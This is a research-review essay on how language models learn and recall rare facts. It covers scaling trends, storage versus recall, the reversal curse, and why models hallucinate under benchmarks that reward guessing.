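Three of Li's results held up in every test that Sturb and LawrenceC ran: accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, total parameters matter more than active ones, and newer models know no more than older ones of the same size. But they reused Li's questions and tiers, so their tests can't remove the part of the straight line between accuracy and log size that comes from the landmarks. The result about newer models matters most for forecasting, and it depends much less on how Li chose the tiers.

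### Newer models of the same size know no more

Small models have become much better at many tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, open models of a given size gain about 2 points a month, or about 24 points a year. Under the proposed "densing law", capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, or grows about elevenfold in a year.

Li tested whether obscure knowledge has improved in the same way, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. With size held fixed, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would imply 1.29 points a month. The table compares this result with trends on other tests, which come from smaller sets of models with published scores.

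| Test | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science reasoning) | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, harder version) | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.03 points |

A model can improve at science questions by learning methods that apply to many of them, but knowing one town's founding year doesn't help it with another town's.

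The test could have missed a small improvement. The upper end of Li's 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, which is what a model would gain from having about 1.8 times as many parameters. The data therefore rule out the elevenfold yearly gain by a wide margin, but developers may still have become noticeably better at teaching models facts.

Newer models could also know more without scoring higher if they decline more questions. Sturb and LawrenceC used the older scoring, which treats a refusal as better than a wrong answer, and still found a trend of no more than 0.4 points a month in either direction. They got similar results when they compared models only with others from the same company or family. More frequent refusals alone are therefore unlikely to explain the flat trend.

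Li attributes the trend to the limit on how much information a parameter can hold. That may be right for small models, which have too little room for everything in their training text. It is less convincing for the largest models, which probably have room to spare but see rare facts too seldom to learn them. For those models, the flat trend reflects developers' choices. Lin and colleagues' success with rewritten training text suggests that a lab that cared about obscure facts could do better than the trend.

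### If labs keep models small

A smaller model is cheaper to run, and steady progress in reasoning lets a lab reduce a model's size without making it worse at most tasks. On Li's line, cutting the number of parameters to a tenth would lower accuracy on obscure facts by 16 points, and a year of better training would recover few of those points. A new model could then be better than last year's at science and programming but recall fewer facts about small towns and minor museums.

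GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 77% on Li's questions. GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72%, and only GPT-5.5 clearly passed GPT-4.1. Li suggests that the intermediate versions had similar numbers of parameters and that GPT-5.5 was considerably larger, though some of the dip may come from refusals. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5 has weaker factual recall than Claude Fable 5 and hallucinates more. The article also describes other labs as opting for speed and lower cost.

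Labs can avoid some of this trade-off with mixture-of-experts models and lookup tables, which add room for facts without a proportional increase in computation. But labs still have to decide that obscure facts are worth the memory and training. One commenter on the article by Sturb and LawrenceC doubted that training on the very long tail would be as worthwhile as spending the same effort on synthetic data and on practice with problems that a computer can check. If the commenter is right, models could stop learning rarer facts for commercial reasons well before they reach any technical limit.

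### Effective mention frequency

Whether a model knows a fact depends on its size and on what Li calls "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state the fact in a form the model can retrieve and use the same name for the subject as the question does. This number is close to the exposure count but excludes documents that use a different name for the subject.

A fact can be rare even when its subject is well known, such as the opening year of a famous bridge. To see which kinds of fact this affects most, Li used the number of Wikipedia language editions that covered each subject to predict how many models would answer each question correctly, then looked at which kinds of question were easier or harder than predicted.

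| Kind of question | Share of models that knew the answer, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| First year of a journal | 20 points higher |
| Founding year of a university | 12 points higher |
| Founding year of a museum | 10 points lower |
| Opening year of a bridge | 22 points lower |
| Founding year of a town or other place | 31 points lower |

Journals probably do well because citations repeat their names alongside years of publication.

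The number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page correlated more strongly with the share of models that answered correctly (0.77) than the number of language editions did (0.50). Once Li took visits into account, editions added no predictive power. This comparison covers only 78 questions, and Li did not count the documents themselves, so effective mention frequency is still inferred from visits and editions.

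The results for computer scientists are similar. Citations and a related measure, the h-index, explain only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognise a researcher. No more than 15% of the models recognised any researcher with fewer than 50 citations. At least 86% recognised people with a widely used piece of software or their own Wikipedia page, however few citations they had, compared with an average of 34% for others with similar citation counts. Tutorials and documentation repeat these people's names far more often than academic papers do.

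Models have more trouble recalling researchers who share a name with other people. At similar citation counts, they recognised researchers with common East Asian names 23% of the time, compared with 45% for those with unusual names. Text about several people with the same name gives a model conflicting associations. Similarly, a well-known novel can make an obscure one with the same title harder to recall.

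Li examined four systems researchers who had many citations but whom few models knew. These cases can't show that models overlook highly cited people. The catalogue had credited three of the researchers with the work of a namesake in another field. The fourth seems to be Dan Suciu, whose official answer is programming languages, although his most-cited work is on databases. Sturb and LawrenceC found that answer doubtful. The results for bridges, journals and towns don't depend on citation counts, and they agree with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that the number of documents mentioning only the subject of a question did little to predict accuracy.

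As models grow, they don't learn everything about a subject at once. They may get a museum's name and city right long before its founding year, because some facts appear in the training data more often than others. On average, 40% of models answered correctly about institutions founded between 1900 and 1950, the best-known group, compared with 26% for those founded since 2000. Models may do better on the newer institutions if people write more about them over time.

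### Newer scores without search

Li's results end in mid-2026, and differences in caution distort them. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a Google benchmark, also provides closed-book scores, meaning scores without search or documents. The researchers started with OpenAI's 4,326 SimpleQA questions and kept 1,000 after removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting answers. About a fifth of the questions ask for a date and another fifth for a person.

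Accuracy on this test has risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so the share of questions not answered correctly fell by almost two-fifths. On another closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, the error rate fell by 35%. Google doesn't disclose the size of either model, so the gain could come from more parameters, better training text or both.

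A model can score high on SimpleQA Verified and still lack much of the tail. OpenAI chose the original questions to be hard for GPT-4, and they cover a fixed set of facts, which models will eventually learn as they grow. Li's hardest tier, by contrast, consists of whatever Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other landmark models missed. A model may also have seen the SimpleQA questions during training, and Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page raises this suspicion about one Qwen model.

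Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, also found that refusals had made scores hard to compare. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told every model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that it should give its best guess. Refusals then fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The new scores are a better measure of what models know, though they include some lucky guesses.

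Without such an instruction, a model's accuracy can rise simply because it guesses more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so its net score was slightly lower. The index that Jackson and colleagues use subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The best score on it rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra, but part of that rise may come from models declining to answer more often rather than knowing more.

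## Are rare facts missing from the weights, or stored and hard to recall?

When a model answers a question wrongly, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. Accuracy scores count both as the same error, but learning a missing fact requires more parameters or more exposures to it, while a stored fact may only need a better way to recall it. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues, from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, claimed that the leading models have already stored nearly all the facts in their test, and that recall is now the main problem.

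### Testing storage and recall separately

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, meaning stored it in its weights, the researchers show it the start of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. In one task, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a question about the bassist that replaces the unfinished sentence. The researchers count the fact as encoded if the model passes either task.

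The model counts as knowing the fact only if it can answer four questions without the passage. Two direct questions follow the article's order and ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band. Each pair has one question worded much like the article and one worded conversationally. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Models answer with and without thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before the final answer. The encoding tasks never allow thinking, because a model could use it to work out a fact it hasn't stored. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

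- **Direct recall:** the model completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it completes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four questions.
- **Recall failure:** it completes the passage but can't answer all four questions even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** it neither completes the passage nor answers all four questions.
- **Inference without encoding:** it fails on the passage but answers all four questions after thinking, perhaps by working from other facts.

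The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 1 | 36 | 62 | 72 |
| Recall with thinking | under 1 | 9 | 22 | 15 |
| Recall failure | 13 | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| Encoding failure | 85 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Inference without encoding | under 1 | under 1 | 1 | under 1 |

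GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, including 26–34% that they could not recall directly. Thinking reduced this share to 11–12%.

Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones.

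### Does scale improve recall?

Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but aren't necessarily better at recalling them.

The rise in recall failures is weak evidence for the second part of that claim, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the smallest Gemma had encoded too few to fail this way often. A better measure is the share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly, which in their results was about 6% at 1 billion parameters, 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Larger models stored more facts and recalled a larger share of them. Recall failures stopped rising after 12 billion parameters.

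### The reversal curse

Models recall a fact less reliably when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this weakness in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on statements about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When the models were given the description and asked for the name, they were no more likely to produce the correct name than random words, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

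A model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so an article that names the band first teaches it to recall the bassist from the band, but not the band from the bassist. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a test of reversed facts, while Llama, which learns only by continuing text, scored 0%.

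The reversal curse matters most for rare facts. A common fact appears many times in training text, in both orders, but a rare one may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore argue that even training on the entire internet would not remove the problem. To address it, they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions.

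On WikiProfile, GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. The difference nearly disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where nine of the 13 models found the reverse questions easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned the link in only one direction, from the band to its bassist. When the options include "Love and Money", the model can recall the band's bassist and check whether the name matches Paterson's. Without options, it has to produce the band's name from Paterson's, which training never taught it to do.

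The strict definition of knowing also widens the gap between encoding and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. By that standard, GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts directly, compared with 17% on the direct questions alone.

### Facts a model has stored but can't produce

Controlled training shows that a model can store a fact and still be unable to use it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, using only sentences like "The capital of X is Y". One copy had seen other capitals in the same form, and the other had seen them in five forms, such as questions and commands.

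Both copies completed the training sentence correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy got 0% right and the second 97.7%. Practice on currencies instead of capitals worked almost as well, so the second copy had learned a general skill for answering in new forms. The first copy had stored the capitals too. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the training sentence produces, its accuracy on list entries rose from 0% to 96%.

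Large models see far more varied text, which probably explains why Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between formal and conversational wording.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. On average, the classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one 40% more often than rankings based on the model's own probabilities did, though the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

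For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply that answer, so this is again evidence of recognition. Choosing the answer the classifier ranked highest among those the model did produce raised accuracy by only 12% in relative terms.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact, even when the question doesn't require several steps of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with or without thinking first, sampling up to 100 answers per question. Thinking made the models more likely to give the correct answer at least once, and for one model it nearly doubled the share of questions with a correct answer. Thinking helped about as much on simple questions as on complex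 ones.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can do more by producing more tokens before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less, and filler became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens. Real reasoning worked better than any amount of filler.

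The rest comes from recalling related facts, which the paper calls factual priming. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer away and showed the model the rest of the list with thinking off. The model still answered correctly, but filler text of the same length didn't help.

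Priming can also mislead the model, because the related facts it generates may be false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of final answers were correct when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because some questions are harder, but a smaller difference remained when comparing answers to the same question.

On WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered no more than about 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. These figures are for models trained to think. Asking the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to give at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but it also made their answers less consistent.

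Developers can also train recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make the model reliably give correct answers it had given only rarely, without teaching it new facts. A model can earn the reward only if it sometimes produces the right answer, so the method can't easily help with facts the model never gets right in 1,000 attempts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model to reason about trivia, which improved its results by 9.9% on trivia but only 0.6% on the harder SimpleQA questions.

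### Could the passage give the answer away?

The WikiProfile passages average 116 words and may help a model guess. A passage that mentions Glasgow, 1985 and three named musicians leaves few plausible bassists. Calderon and colleagues removed answers that looked guessable, and the smallest Gemma completed only 14% of the facts, so fluency alone isn't enough to guess most of them. But a larger model knows more about Scottish bands and can make better guesses, so the 95–98% figure may be somewhat too high. Giving models similar passages about events after their training ended would measure how often they guess correctly.

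*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem using a much smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer. In 13 of 16 open models, this hint corrected 40–50% of wrong answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share of them that the hint corrected did not shrink.

A hint like this also narrows down the answer, so someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris. The researchers therefore took questions where the correct opening of the answer was not among the model's own likely choices, and gave the model either that opening or a wrong one of the same type and similar probability. Four models continued the correct opening more confidently than the wrong one 60–67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

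If a model always prefers the correct opening for a fact it has stored and chooses at random otherwise, it would have stored 20–34% of these facts. The hint corrected 40–45% of such errors in two Llama models, so some of the corrections were probably guesses. A full passage reveals much more than one token does, so guessing could account for more of the successes on WikiProfile.

### The deeper tail

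WikiProfile doesn't test the rarest facts. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could study small models too. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers favour this text for training, and other websites often copy it, so even a fact from a little-visited article may appear fairly often during training.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested rarer facts in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, using 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, for each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, at least 58% were unknown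 for each model.

They argue that these facts are missing from the weights, because models never gave the correct answer in eight attempts for 91–98% of the unknown ones. That is weak evidence, since the hidden-knowledge study found facts that models had stored but didn't produce in 1,000 attempts. Different models also failed on largely the same facts. This could mean that their training texts share gaps, or that some facts are hard for every model to recall. A test with the source passages would help separate these explanations.

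A model may store information about a subject that its training text mentions only once. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, whose training text is public, to find subjects that appeared in that text exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 54% of multiple-choice questions about these subjects correctly, while a classifier reading its internal activity scored 84%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing produces different results on each test, but the gap suggests that the model had stored more than it expressed. The gap was smaller in larger models.

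A model can encode almost everything in WikiProfile even though the best models answer only about a quarter of Li's hardest questions, because those questions concern rarer facts and come without a passage, so they test recall. The hardest tier may also include facts that the landmark models had stored but failed to recall. If the best models directly recalled 63% of the facts they had stored, as Gemini 3 Pro does with rare Wikipedia facts, a score of 25% would mean that they had stored about 40% of the facts in the hardest tier. They probably recall such obscure facts less readily, so the stored share could be higher, but the results don't show that it is close to 95%.

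The two findings are compatible if facts can be stored more or less strongly. A model may need only a weak trace of a fact to complete a familiar passage, a stronger one to answer a question after thinking, and a still stronger one to answer immediately. The results from first-token hints are consistent with this. Giving the model the first token of the correct answer fixed about two-thirds of errors when that token had been its second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third when the token had ranked below the top thousand.

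### What more scale and more thinking should do

If most errors come from missing facts, models should keep improving as they get larger, and thinking should add little. Results on Arabic facts fit this pattern. When asked in Arabic, Gemma 4 12B knew 6.5% of them and the 31B version knew 12.9%. Thinking raised the 12B model's share only to 9.0%. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120B wrote 20 times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but the share of facts it knew rose by less than 5 percentage points.

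If most errors are failures of recall, thinking should help a lot and storing more facts should help very little. GPT-5's results on WikiProfile fit this prediction. Thinking raised the share of facts it could recall from 62% to 84%, while storing the facts still missing from its weights could add at most about 5 points.

Each view is therefore probably right about a different part of the tail. For facts that models have stored, better thinking and training in recall could remove many errors without more parameters. Better recall can't supply facts a model never stored, which is the problem in the deepest part of the tail. The larger Gemma 3 models stored more facts and recalled a greater share of them, so scale helps with both storage and recall.

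## Must a model guess about what it has not learned?

A model asked about a fact it never stored can abstain or guess, and a guess at a birthday or a founding year is almost always wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, has to guess under certain conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to direct questions and to training text that sometimes includes "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The proofs don't apply to post-trained models, and the two later papers attribute much of the remaining guessing to how developers test models.

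### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require skill, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated too.

A language model predicts text, and it is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability make up, on average, the same share of real text. Kalai and Vempala use a post about someone who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday to illustrate why this leads to false statements. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", and probably "salad" as well. If the same model writes whole posts, it will produce plausible but false statements about what people ate.

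Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If a model gave too little probability to the answers it rates as likely, it could lower its loss simply by scaling all of those probabilities up by a common factor. Both early papers reproduce a plot from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, showing that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. The plot covers one old model choosing among four options, but the theorems concern free answers, for which calibration is much harder to measure.

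### From judging answers to giving them

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound from an easier task, judging whether an answer is valid. Half of the answers in this task are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are random wrong ones. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/W, where W is the number of wrong answers to the question, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

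error in answering ≥ 2 × error in judging − V/W − δ

V is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers that it rates above 1/W and how often real text gives those same answers. (If questions differ in their numbers of answers, V is the largest number of valid ones and W the smallest number of wrong ones.)

The judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a valid one. If it accepts a wrong answer, the model must produce that answer with a probability above 1/W, which is at least twice the answer's weight in the judging task. If it rejects a valid answer, the argument relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the answers the judge rejects the same total probability as they have in real text. There are few valid answers and each rejected one gets at most 1/W, so they account for little of this total,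 and the rest must go to wrong answers.

If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the judge can't tell the right date from the others and will be wrong half the time on average. If a fifth of the questions are about such birthdays, the judge's error rate is at least 10%, and the model must get about 20% of all questions wrong.

### The singleton bound

To use this result, we need the missing mass, which here is the chance that a question concerns a fact the training text never stated. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Remove one statement at random from the training text. It is new to the remaining text only if its fact appears nowhere else, which means that the fact is a singleton. The chance that the next statement will be new is therefore about

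missing mass ≈ number of singletons / number of statements

This Good–Turing estimate works for any set of frequencies, as long as the statements are independent. With a million statements, it is within 0.6 percentage points of the true value at least 99% of the time, according to a formula in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Combining the estimate with the judging argument gives the theorem. For D training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

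wrong-answer share ≥ singletons/D − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln D)/√D − δ

The theorem has several conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- The training examples are independent and contain no errors, though some may be "I don't know".
- People ask each question as often as it comes up in the training text.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

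Birthdays fit these conditions fairly well. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/W is about 0.5%. If a training set has a billion statements of birthdays, and a fifth of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the term with the square root is another 0.5%, and a perfectly calibrated model must answer at least 18.9% of questions wrongly. With a million statements this minimum falls to 7.7%, and with 100,000 it disappears, because chance could account for too much of the singleton count.

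The bound is also nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every birthday it sees and picks a random date for the rest. In the example with a billion statements, this learner would be wrong about 20% of the time. It gets every singleton right, so the theorem doesn't mean that models fail on facts they have seen once. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many facts the model has never seen.

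The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. A larger model can't learn facts that are missing from its training text, and changing the architecture doesn't remove this limit as long as the model stays calibrated and the conditions hold.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training text contains falsehoods or states facts in several ways. But if facts follow patterns, a model can do better than chance on ones it hasn't seen. The earlier theorem, about text written without a prompt, assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under a weaker version of this assumption, the bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training set is too large relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out.

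The bound also doesn't explain many known errors. Authors, universities and catalogues all repeat the titles of papers, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. Another possible cause is that models often fail to learn facts they have seen several times, as they have in experiments.

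### What a power law adds

If facts follow a power law with tail exponent α, the number of distinct facts in D statements grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the number of singletons grows at the same rate. Dividing by D gives

missing mass ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

This is the data exponent of the quantization model and of Hutter's lookup table.

Probabilists study this problem as balls thrown at an infinite row of boxes, where each box here stands for a fact and each ball for a statement. Karlin worked out the main results in 1967. *On the accuracy of the poissonisation in the infinite occupancy scheme* (Chebunin, 2017) recounts that Karlin allowed the power law to vary by a slowly changing factor. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) extends this work, with formulas that confirm the exponent above and show that the share of occupied boxes with exactly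 one ball tends to 1/(1+α).

For α = 0.24, 81% of the distinct facts appear exactly once, 8% twice and 3% three times. The table shows the formulas' results for an infinite list of facts with this α.

| Statements in the text | Distinct facts | Singletons, as a share of distinct facts | Singletons, as a share of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 93,000 | 81% | 7.5% |
| 1 billion | 24 million | 81% | 2.0% |
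| 1 trillion | 6.4 billion | 81% | 0.5% |

The last two columns count the same singletons but divide by different totals. More text doesn't reduce the share of distinct facts that are singletons, because it keeps adding new facts that appear only once. The share of statements that are singletons does fall, but slowly.

The theorem's bound depends on the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, not the share of distinct facts. This is easy to miss because Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should get at least 20% of them wrong. In the birthday example, the 800 million repeated statements might cover 8 million well-known people, with 100 statements each. The 200 million singletons would then cover 96% of the people but make up only 20% of the statements, and the bound would be about 20%. Kalai and Vempala also say that under power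 laws a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. That is a fraction of distinct entities, so it doesn't keep the bound constant.

Gnedin and colleagues also show that, conversely, if the expected number of singletons settles at a constant share of distinct facts, between 0 and 1, the frequencies must follow a power law of this general kind. A company could therefore estimate α for facts by counting the singletons in its own training text, without relying on loss curves or scholarly concepts.

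The last column probably underestimates what a model would lack. It leaves out facts that appear too rarely in the text for the model to learn, and it weights questions by how often they come up in text rather than how often people ask them.

### How "I don't know" escapes the bound

Under the theorem, a model can avoid hallucinating if it is miscalibrated, which the term δ measures. The table compares three hypothetical models that know every birthday in their training text, assuming that a fifth of the questions are about birthdays the text never gave. It ignores the small term for sampling error.

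| What the model does with unseen birthdays | Wrong answers | δ | Guaranteed minimum of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a date at random | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% |
| Always says 1 January | 19.9% | 19.9% | none |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 20% | none |

The model that abstains makes no errors, but it is badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because real text about these people includes a date and the model's output never does. Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent errors, since the model that always outputs 1 January is just as miscalibrated and still wrong.

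Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text only partly solves the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in the text, and it still guesses on the remaining questions about unseen facts. Post-training can go further by rewarding the model for abstaining whenever its confidence is low.

A calibrated base model has the information it needs to avoid guessing. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates when asked for someone's birthday, those probabilities show that it doesn't know the answer. Assistants don't always act on such signs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

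### A test with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated 10,000 new records. As singletons rose from 0% to 100% of the training records, false records rose from about 0% to about 50% of the generated ones.

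This agrees with the direction of the effect the theory predicts but is a weak test of its size. Under the original bound, a model trained only on singletons must have a miscalibration of at least 50% to be wrong no more than half the time. Miscalibration rose with the share of singletons, but Miao and Kearns chose not to fit an exact formula because the coefficients varied too much between models. A bigram model can also produce a false record by joining parts of two true ones, which is a limitation of the model rather than of its data.

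They then fine-tuned four small language models on artificial biographies, and again the models made fewer false statements when fewer facts were singletons. They also tried to miscalibrate a model on purpose by repeating some training examples. In one model, T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while an untreated model's accuracy kept improving.

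The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to current assistants. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to theirs, repetition near the end of training increased false statements. Repetition at the start reduced them, but only by 8–10%. These models were also writing freely, so they could avoid errors by writing more about the people whose biographies they had seen repeatedly. A user who asks about one obscure person takes away that option. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal.)

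The results support repeating selected facts, although many developers remove duplicates from training text. But copying the whole training set would not help. Every singleton would appear twice, so the singleton count would drop to zero, but the model would have no new facts. The Good–Turing estimate would stop working because the statements would no longer be independent.

### Why tests reward guessing

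Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a student who wants the highest score should never leave a blank. For the same reason, a developer who chooses between versions of a model by accuracy will favour the ones that guess.

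Penalties for wrong answers change the best strategy. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

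Few popular tests have such penalties. Kalai and colleagues examined ten, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its instructions an honest refusal could rank below a helpful answer with factual errors.

Accuracy can misrank two models' knowledge when one declines more questions than the other. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess and that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

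The *Nature* paper also tests whether the scoring rule discourages a simple remedy, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers come from subtracting rounded scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Correct, without / with the check | Wrong, without / with the check |
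|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 61 | 28 / 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 42 | 44 / 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 36 | 47 / 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 34 | 30 / 20 |

The check lowered GPT-5's share of wrong answers by about 30 points and its share of right answers by 7. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but GPT-5 would drop on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers lose no points and abstain when they lose many. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at each penalty they tried, including zero. At zero, however, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The result therefore shows that a model can adapt to a stated rule, but not that it can abstain without losing accuracy. Users also rarely say how bad an error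 would be, so a model that behaves well under stated rules may still misjudge when to guess on ordinary questions.

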